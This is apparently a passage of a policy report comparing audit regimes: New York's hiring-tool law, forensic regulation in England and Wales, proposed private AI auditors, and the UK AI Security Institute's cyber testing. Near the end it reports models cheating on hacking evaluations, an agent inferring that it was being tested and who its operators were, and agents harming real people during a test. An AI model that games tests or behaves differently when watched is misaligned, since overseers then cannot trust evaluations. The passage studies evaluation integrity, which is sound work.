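New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies the same approach to software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

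When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men hold the top 20 places. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will meet no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, so they may gain from more demanding rules, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

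Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Nobody knows how many they should have published, because companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to override other conclusions. If an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt or does not use such a tool.

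The law also leaves much of the audit's content open. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Even a fair tool could lead to unfair hiring if a recruiter follows its advice more for some groups than for others, just as an analyst's wrong estimate can distort a likelihood ratio.

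The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

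The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Even a working hotline would miss many cases, because an employer that considers itself exempt has no reason to tell applicants about the tool. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to handle complaints better, with written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

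WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. More investigators could catch employers who misjudge whether the law covers them, but they would first have to find those employers, and the law doesn't give them a list of companies that use hiring tools.

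### Writing requirements that an auditor can check

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and any steps that must come first. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view after carrying out audits under Local Law 144. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, they call for criteria that let an auditor decide unambiguously whether a system has met them.

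The requirement to "consider" wrong estimates could become something like this: "Before testing, the laboratory shall state which types of sample it intends to interpret, what error rates it will accept and why its number of test samples is sufficient. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors without knowing the true number. The laboratory shall publish the error rates for each type of sample and shall not use the software on types whose error rates exceed its limits." Each laboratory would remain free to choose its range and sample size, which answers much of the board's objection. The testing would take analysts away from waiting cases. A laboratory could still set lax limits, but defence lawyers could see and challenge them.

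Jin and colleagues also want defence lawyers and independent scientists to help write the standards, since laboratories have reason to prefer flexible wording. A useful first step for Local Law 144 would be to require every employer that uses a hiring tool to register it and explain any claim to be exempt. The city would then know how many audits to expect.

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI companies, in December 2023. Companies can already seek certification under it. The European Union's standards for its AI Act, by contrast, have run late. To qualify for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an organisation must define which activities its AI management system covers, set criteria for judging risks, assess how its systems could affect people, and audit itself. These are some of the preliminary steps missing from ASB 018. But the organisation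 chooses its own risk criteria, and the certificate covers its management system rather than the accuracy of a particular model, much as accreditation covered the procedures of Colorado's laboratories.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. Under ASB 018, by contrast, the laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the evidence of compliance. Outside auditors should be harder to satisfy, but they can check only what the management standard requires, so a company could earn a certificate without publishing an error rate for any of its models.

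## Forensic science in England and Wales after the state laboratory closed

Until 2012 the Forensic Science Service, a government-owned company, did most of the laboratory work for the police in England and Wales. In December 2010 the government announced that it would close the company, which was losing about £2 million a month, and leave the work to private laboratories and the police. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, reports that neither the Lord Chief Justice nor the Forensic Science Regulator knew of the plan. According to the magazine, no other country leaves all its forensic science to the police and to companies that mainly serve the police.

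In England and Wales, the government handed forensic work to a market more than a decade before anyone had legal powers to enforce the quality of that work. Some researchers want private firms to do most AI auditing too.

### The market for laboratory work

After the closure, each of the 43 police forces decided which forensic work to do itself, what to buy and which company to buy it from. Whenever a force took work in-house, the companies had less income to pay for the same laboratories. In 2011, a UK Parliament committee had already reported a "widespread view that the forensics market was fragile" and worried that the police were starting to compete with their suppliers. Gary Pugh ran the Metropolitan Police's forensic services for 17 years and later became the regulator. He admitted in the hearings published as the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science*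 (2025) that he had helped make the police both buyer and provider.

In January 2018 Key Forensic Services, one of the few large suppliers left, went into administration, and the police had to find emergency money to keep it working on their cases. In June 2019 a ransomware attack halted work at Eurofins, which was doing about half of the outsourced casework at the time, and a backlog of about 20,000 samples built up.

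Eurofins has since become even more dominant. Paul Gibson, the chief constable who leads on forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Eurofins and its sister company Cellmark had about 80 percent of the market for physical evidence. The two companies share managing and commercial directors. Only three smaller suppliers remain, so the police would have few alternatives if Eurofins failed or the regulator had to stop it from working.

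Police purchasing of forensic services has become more orderly. Forces used to run competing tenders at the same time. BlueLight Commercial, a company owned by the police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, took on forensic purchasing around 2022. It now schedules the tenders, uses standard specifications and lets prices rise with inflation. Jo Osborne, one of its directors, said suppliers had once been barely surviving but were now in a much better position. The five companies still depend heavily on the police, and only about 9 percent of Eurofins's work is for the defence.

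The market also fails to support skills that the police rarely need. Witnesses gave the examples of fibre, mark and trace analysis and some kinds of toxicology. A laboratory that is paid per test has little reason to keep a fibres expert who may be idle for months. Claude Roux, an Australian forensic scientist, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that private companies could concentrate on profitable work, mainly DNA. But a DNA profile may show whose cells are on a coat without showing how they got there, which fibres or marks can help to establish. Osborne suggested paying companies a retainer to keep such experts available.

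Research has the same difficulty, because a company that funds a new method bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the courts. In 2019 the parliamentary committee's earlier report, *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*, recommended a National Institute for Forensic Science to set research priorities and direct funding. The committee was still asking for one in 2026.

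### What the regulator can do

The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in the late 2000s, but for more than a decade the regulator could only advise. Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021, and the first code with legal force took effect in October 2023. When Pugh became regulator in 2021, he asked which organisations he regulated, and nobody had a list. His first survey found 77.

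The code defines 51 forensic activities, of which it covered 34 at first and now covers 36. Marc Bailey, who succeeded Pugh in 2025, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the rest were left out only for lack of time and resources. Every organisation must name a senior person who is accountable for its compliance. Practitioners must declare whether they comply with the code and, if not, explain what they have done to reduce the risk, such as validating the method. Defence lawyers can use a failure to comply to argue that the court should exclude the evidence. By December 2025 they had rarely done so, which Pugh blamed partly on delays in the courts.

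The regulator can also investigate a substantial risk to criminal cases, demand information and issue a compliance notice. Pugh first used the power to demand information when he examined how police calculated a vehicle's speed from CCTV footage. After he wrote to organisations about the risks, 15 police organisations stopped this work immediately. He told them to review their old cases. Other forces and private companies took over many of the current cases, so the regulator had to examine their methods too.

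Even a laboratory that meets the code can produce unreliable results. One company that tested drivers' blood for drugs was fully accredited and appeared to comply with the code, but problems with its work led to the withdrawal of 1,700 prosecutions. The company reported the problems itself. Bailey now receives three or four reports of problems a week, including near misses. Pugh said defence experts, who study a laboratory's work closely on behalf of the accused, were another important source of reports.

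The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a non-profit company, carries out the routine inspections. It visits accredited laboratories every year, reassesses them fully every four years and can arrive unannounced after a complaint. The laboratories typically pay about £20,000 a year for this, though the smallest pay as little as £6,000. UKAS had accredited 92 forensic organisations by December 2025, up from 71 in 2020, but the share of them that met the code stayed at about two-thirds.

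Bailey has 14 staff, no formal inspection powers and no responsibility for the health of the market. He considered his powers adequate but wanted a clearer right to inspect and penalties that rise with an organisation's size, because a large company could disregard a small penalty.

### Digital forensics

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of data from phones, computers and other devices. It is the type of forensic work most like software auditing, because examiners have to understand products that manufacturers constantly change. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* reports that more than 20,000 devices were waiting for examination. Jayne Meir, the police lead for digital forensics, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the number had stayed about the same since 2022, although devices now hold more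 data. She conceded that the police had not achieved the "transformational shift" that their 2020 strategy promised by 2025.

Forces start counting a device in the backlog at different stages. An officer may seize a phone weeks or months before an investigator sends it to the digital unit, so the total, like Wisconsin's figures, may leave out part of the delay. Officers also add to the queue by seizing every device at a scene and asking for them all to be examined at once, when one or two might be enough.

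The regulator originally wanted digital units to be accredited by October 2017, and many missed the deadline. The committee's witnesses did not say how many have since been accredited. Pugh's survey found very low compliance in four activities, including digital forensics. When he first asked forces, some specialist units replied that colleagues elsewhere in the force were ignoring the rules. He then asked each force to report on everyone doing the work, and the compliance rate fell because the responses now included units he had missed.

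Steve Rick told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that, to the best of his knowledge, no police force in England and Wales had applied for accreditation in cell site analysis, which uses phone network data to work out where a phone has been. He knew of four private companies that had obtained accreditation and five more that were trying. Rick runs an accredited company that sells this analysis, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

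A digital unit seeking accreditation has to show that its methods work. To validate a tool that extracts data from phones, examiners can put known messages and photographs on test phones, delete some, run the tool and record what it misses. The result strictly applies only to the combinations of phone model, phone software and tool version they tested. Twenty phone models, three versions of the phones' software and two versions of the tool make 120 combinations, and each new version of the tool adds 60. Examiners can't test them all, so they have to decide which changes are likely to matter. AI testers have to make the same judgement when a developer updates a model.

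Police units made this burden heavier by working separately. Pugh found 59 organisations validating digital methods and writing standards of competence independently. Suppose validating one tool takes ten days. All 59 working alone would spend 590 days, but only 126 if one validated the tool and the others each spent two days checking that it works on their own equipment. The police's Forensic Capability Network, set up in 2020 to do such tasks once for everyone, helps forces with accreditation. But Sarah Morris, a professor of digital forensics, said forces were still reinventing methods that others already had.

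Morris also said that the range of devices had grown far beyond phones. Her cases have included washing machines, and police now collect data from doorbells and alarm systems. Commercial tools may not cover cheap or unusual devices, and phone encryption can delay or prevent an examination. Police employers pay for examiners' expensive training, and industry can then offer those examiners much more money. Some examiners also leave because of the distressing material they have to view.

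Accreditation has driven out some of the smallest suppliers. Morris knew sole traders, many of them working for the defence, who could not afford it and struggled to get insurance without it. Besides paying UKAS's fees, a sole trader has to document and validate every method alone. When these experts leave, the regulator loses some of the people best placed to find mistakes.

Rick defended accreditation as essential and said it had forced his company to write down its procedures and test them against known data. Morris supported the purpose of accreditation but warned that "we are confusing consistency of evidence with quality of evidence". For example, two examiners who follow the same approved procedure can both misread what a file shows about its owner.

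The regulator has adapted the rules for some tasks. Police officers who collect CCTV recordings follow a national training framework instead of seeking laboratory accreditation. Pugh's first survey found very low compliance, because forces did not understand their own framework. After he made clear that he could enforce the framework, the number of officers who had met its requirements rose to more than 70,000, and a later recount put it at 120,000.

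### Differences between forces, and Scotland's single service

Police inspectors found in 2022 that some forces began examining devices within weeks, while others took 18 months to start. Meir said in December 2025 that the gap remained, although all forces could deal quickly with urgent cases. About a third of forces used cloud systems to store and review evidence, and about a third used software to sort through it automatically. Richer forces could buy these systems sooner. Five forces in the East Midlands share one forensic service, and Gibson said Yorkshire, the Humber and other areas had similar arrangements.

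Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in January 2026 that the government did not know exactly how much forces spent on forensic science or how long the delays were. She estimated that they spent about £550 million a year, including £90 million on private companies. Gibson had estimated £500 million to £550 million for in-house work alone, plus about £60 million for outsourced physical forensics. In both estimates, most of the spending is on work done within the police. But private companies are the only providers of 19 of the 36 activities under the code, compared with seven for the police, and they do most of the DNA profiling and toxicology.

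Scotland has had a single public forensic service since 2007. Since 2013 its director and the chief constable have both reported to the Scottish Police Authority, so neither manages the other. Officials call this separation a "sterile corridor". The director, Fiona Douglas, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that scientists worked closely with detectives and that standards were the same across the country. Her service receives about 3.6 percent of the Scottish policing budget, and she described having to negotiate that share every year as the model's biggest challenge.

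Douglas gave no turnaround times or error rates, so her evidence cannot show whether Scottish laboratories are faster or more accurate. Police Scotland examines most phones and computers itself, so the Scottish service is a poor guide to digital work. Roux pointed out that the Australian Federal Police runs a respected laboratory under police control. He thought that leadership and a scientific culture mattered more than organisational structure.

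### The Lords report and the government's plan

The House of Lords committee published its report in February 2026. According to *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026), a barrister's review of the report, the committee called the market dysfunctional and "a near monopoly". The report cited an analysis of 218 Court of Appeal rulings from 2010 to 2016 on unsafe convictions, in which around a third of the misleading evidence was forensic. This shows how much harm bad forensic evidence can do, but not that the market caused it, since many of the trials must have taken place before the state laboratory closed.

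The committee wanted a minister in each of the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice to take responsibility for forensic science. It also wanted police forces to publish standard figures on their capacity and mistakes, and defence experts to receive at least the rates that prosecutors pay theirs. It welcomed the government's plan for a National Forensic Service within a new National Police Service, but wanted strict separation between the two. In the meantime, a national institute would preserve rare skills and measure capacity.

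The UK Government published its *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) on 21 April. According to Miller, the government agreed to create the National Forensic Service but was less supportive of the sterile corridor, preferring to rely on the regulator, and largely ignored the proposal for an interim institute. Jones had said in January that she saw no need for Scottish-style separation. Angela Gallop, a prominent forensic scientist, objected in a letter seen by The Justice Gap that the plan placed forensic science "firmly within policing and the prosecution".

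The Home Office has had a director of forensic services since September 2025, but the national service will take much longer. According to Westminster Brief's *National Police Service*, a minister told the Lords that legislation would come when parliamentary time allowed and that integration would continue into the next Parliament. At the end of June 2026, Miller still described the service as a proposal that would not take full effect until 2034.

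### The proposal for private AI auditors

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, should check frontier developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the work but may gain from more demand for it.

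The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

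Suppose a company claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. A level 1 auditor might test the version the company supplies. A level 2 auditor might also interview staff and read internal records to check that customers receive the same version. A company determined to cheat could still falsify records, as Missy Woods did in Colorado.

To keep auditors independent, the paper calls for disclosure of their financial ties to the companies they audit and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and those companies. Contracts would have standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also recommends accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an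 auditor's accreditation. The table compares some of these safeguards with forensic science in England and Wales.

| Proposed for AI auditing | Forensic science in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Accreditation of auditors | In place, but many police digital units lack it |
| A supervisor with power over auditors | Legal powers in use only since 2023; 14 staff |
| Standard contract terms | A common purchasing route since about 2022, but police still choose which tests to buy |
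| Payment that makes auditors less dependent on clients | Absent: police pay the laboratories, and laboratories pay UKAS |
| A stated level of assurance | A declaration of compliance, or an explanation of the risks |
| New reviews after major changes or incidents | Yearly visits, with extra ones after complaints |

Payment would be a harder problem in AI auditing than in forensic science. English police want evidence that helps their case, but they are not usually the ones being tested. An AI company would be paying for an examination of itself, as manufacturers do when they hire the European Union's "notified bodies" to assess their products. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but have not settled on one.

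The English market also suggests a gap in the proposal. None of the paper's eight recommended next steps deals with an auditor going out of business or one firm taking over most of the market. Investigators may need an AI auditor's test results long after a model's release, just as courts may need a laboratory's records many years after a trial. A licence could require auditors to deposit their records with a public archive and plan for handing over unfinished work.

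### The case for private supply

Private firms can pay specialists more than the police usually do. Jake Moore, who spent ten years in a police digital unit before joining a security company, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that police pay scales offered little room to progress. Eurofins told the UK Parliament that it spent more than half its revenue on people. AI companies pay far more than police forces, so a public AI auditor paying ordinary civil service salaries could find it even harder to keep staff.

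A small company can also develop a skill that no single police force needs full-time. Rick's company, Forensic Analytics, has grown from three men in 2013 to 70 employees, and he says most British police forces use its software. Outside firms can also take on extra work quickly, as private laboratories did in Colorado, so the state does not have to employ enough people for its busiest month. Members of the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, an independent inquiry that strongly criticised the present system, told the UK Parliament that a market still provided "a really good basis for forensic science".

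AI auditors might also avoid the low prices that weakened forensic laboratories, since the largest AI developers have much more money than police forces. But if the law requires an audit without specifying how thorough it must be, a developer could still buy the cheapest one. With so few frontier developers, auditors would depend on each client. A firm with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if it published a damning report on one of them and that client left. A public body could reduce that risk by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

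The state would still need its own experts to judge whether a private audit was sound, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool. The Forensic Science Regulator's budget was less than £800,000 a year before a recent increase of about 20 percent, and it is still less than 0.2 percent of what police forces spend on forensic science.

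## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government employs its own experts to test AI models at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's budget is £66 million a year, about 70 times that of the Forensic Science Regulator. AISI examines leading models before their public release, but no law requires developers to provide them.

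The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier AI. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and took its present name in February 2025. The institute reported just over 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024, and the team had more than 100 by mid-2026. It can hire people whom AI companies and universities have already trained, whereas Colorado's crime laboratories need about two years to train a DNA scientist.

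To attract technical staff, the institute pays more than the civil service normally does. In its 2025 job advertisements, most offers for these roles were between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. AI companies can still pay much more. Several of AISI's listed leaders came from those companies, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who previously led the governance team at OpenAI. These leaders know how developers work, but the public has to trust them to judge their former employers fairly.

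The institute cannot license models, demand access or stop a release. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers may give it more than a law would require, such as a version of a model without its safeguards, but they can also refuse. The institute needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, but by the time they are available, it is too late to influence their release. In the two years or so to the end of 2025, it tested more than 30 frontier models.

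### One test, from access to report

The institute's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but the builders deliberately put none in this one.

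OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so that it would not refuse to attack. The institute tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026. In each run, the model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research section without instructions on how to do so.

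GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. By the calculation used for Houston's blind tests, 12 successes in 12 independent runs support a true success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

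OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the tests. The institute published its results on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch, though it may have shared them with OpenAI earlier. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. The results supported that rating, but the institute could not have blocked the launch if it had disagreed.

Only OpenAI's models have been tested on Zero Energy so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI's models with their main competitors.

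### How a token budget changes the score

AI models process text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. A token budget limits how much a model may read and produce during one attempt at a task. An AI agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so it can use millions of tokens while writing far less new text. If it reaches the limit before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with a larger budget.

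McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 and seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted five of the benchmarks, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The other two benchmarks tested hacking and used data the institute had already collected.

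The researchers gave each model five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. The model learned whether each answer it submitted was right in one condition, and only that the program had saved the answer in the other. A model could submit up to 999 answers in an attempt, and when its record of the work grew too long, it wrote a summary and carried on. The table compares scores at the budgets published tests typically use with scores at the larger budgets. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

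| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

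The two large gains are uncertain, each with a margin of more than ten points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because published software tests already allow large budgets, which left less room for improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two software benchmarks improved by about 25 percent when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

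Results on hacking tests are particularly sensitive to the token budget. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's short hacking tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the short tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million.

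Testing with a fixed budget also understates a newer model's ability more than an older one's. Suppose an old model solves 30 percent of tasks with a small budget and 32 percent with a large one, while a new model solves 35 and 50 percent. The new model leads by 5 points with the small budget and 18 with the large one. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving.

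AISI measured how the token budget affected the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly two hours to 14. It also made the trend over the previous year about 60 percent steeper, so a doubling that seemed to take eight months would take five. An official who saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both the danger and how fast it was growing.

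A generous budget can also make a model look more useful than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised scores by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but by nine when they were not. This feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice is not told whether the answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues also scored each model on its best answer, even if it later submitted a worse one, as often happened on the medical questions.

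Work outside the institute supports the main finding but also shows its limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that allowing up to 32 times the normal time closed most of the gap between two programs for running OpenAI models as agents. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on one security benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on another, which tests defensive work. Testers therefore have to find the right budget for each kind of task.

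### What testing longer tasks may cost

By AISI's rounded figures, a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. Going from a minute to an hour takes about 5.9 doublings. If the number of tokens rises a thousandfold over that range, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 each time the task length doubles.

The institute's fitted relationship is less steep. It has the form

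tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the tokens by 2ᵇ, or between 1.6 and 2. Even with b at 1, a minute's task that took 1,000 tokens would imply only 2.4 million for a 40-hour week, far short of billions. The two descriptions cannot both hold over the whole range. The fitted relationship comes from the cheapest successful run on each task, so typical runs may use many more tokens.

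The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, offers a rough check on these rates. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, a 20-hour task would need about 8 million with b at 0.7, 20 million with b at 1, and 115 million if tokens tripled with each doubling of task length. The institute found that models needed at least 30 million, which is closest to the 20 million estimate. One task is not enough evidence to choose between the rates, so all three are worth keeping.

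Models can also handle longer tasks each year. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, measures task length by how long a task takes a human, and tracks the length at which models succeed 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The next table applies that growth to the $168 median cost of a run on Zero Energy, assuming that the price of a token stays the same and that testers lengthen their tasks as fast as models improve.

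| Tokens when task length doubles | Growth in tokens per year | Cost of one run after a year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times as many | 5 times | $850 | $4,300 |
| Twice as many | 10 times | $1,700 | $17,000 |
| Three times as many | 39 times | $6,500 | $255,000 |

After two years, 12 runs would cost about $3 million at the highest rate, a serious expense even for the institute, and about $200,000 at the middle rate.

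Falling prices may offset much of this growth. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as considerably cheaper than its predecessor. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a successful run fell by 61 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A fall of that size every five months would fully offset the middle rate of growth, and one about every three months would offset the highest. But the saving came from repeating the same task with a better model, so it may reflect greater efficiency as well as lower prices.

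The extrapolation also assumes that a relationship measured on software and hacking tasks holds for work several times longer, and that newer models will need as many tokens as older ones did for a task of the same length. Either assumption may prove wrong. The institute's trend changed when the computing budget changed, so METR's doubling time also depends partly on how much computing each model received.

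ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two are equal steps on METR's scale.

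In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the trend badly overstates what models can do in ordinary work. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its internal use, and 41 times Google's. If he is right, testers of everyday office work can use much shorter tasks than the table assumes. Hacking is different because a program can check whether an attack succeeded, and models do best on work of that kind.

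### Computing, test design or expert analysis?

Tokens were a small part of the cost of Zero Energy. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, less than the institute would pay one researcher for two weeks. A broad set of tests costs more. The institute's 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens for one model. That would cost at most about $41,000 at the $2.30 per million tokens implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The institute can easily afford this, but it may be a lot for a small body such as Kenya's.

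The length of each run may become a problem sooner than the price. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run fitted into the four days of testing in November. If runs became ten times as long over the next year, the median would be more than six days, and the institute could not finish them all in four days even if it started them all at once. Faster models would help, as they did between the two versions of Astra.

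Test design is the clearest bottleneck today. Zero Energy took five months to prepare. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of 2.6 in that time, so a network twice as hard as the best models can manage when work begins would be solvable by the time it was ready. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the first tests, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Now that two models have solved the range every time, the institute can still use it to compare their speed and cost, but not to measure how much further their abilities go.

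Building several networks of increasing difficulty at the same time would help, since some would remain unsolved. But this requires more security specialists, who are scarce, and some of their work will be out of date before anyone uses it. Crime laboratories rarely have this problem, because a good method for measuring blood alcohol still works when the levels are higher.

Expert analysis will become harder as runs grow longer. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 55 million words. Most of that was probably the model rereading its own work. If only 1 percent was new text, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 37 hours to read that text from one run and about 11 working weeks to read it from all 12. The institute published its report 18 days after testing ended, so its staff must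 have divided the reading, used software or read selectively.

A program can score a model by checking whether it reached its goal, without anyone reading the record. But someone has to examine what the model did to explain how it succeeded and to determine whether the test measured what it was supposed to.

### Cheating and mistakes in the tests

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model cheats when it gets a task marked as solved without doing the work the test was meant to measure. Cheating may reveal something important about the model's behavior, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

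Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on ten of those 60. Its score is 60 percent if they accept those ten passes, 50 percent if they count them as failures and about 56 percent if they exclude the ten tasks. Any of these figures could be wrong, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Firearms researchers face the same choice about how to count inconclusive answers. Testers should publish all three figures and, where possible, fix the tasks and rerun them.

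Models may also recognise when the institute is testing them. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a restricted test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. An agent that can work this out may behave differently from one that thinks it is working for a customer. The institute also had to tighten the security of its test systems that year, after agents in one of its July tests acted against real people and organisations.

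Testers' mistakes can also distort a result. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. According to Zorz, they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The 12 successes are therefore good evidence about the later stages of the attack, but they do not show how often the model would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

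Other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than it might be in a real company. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the builders had turned off one of Windows's security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. But a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper might have made the models more effective. The institute published these limits with its results. Re-running the test with the router fixed would resolve the most important doubt, and would cost about $2,000 in tokens if the runs cost about the same as before.

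### Agreeing on methods with other countries

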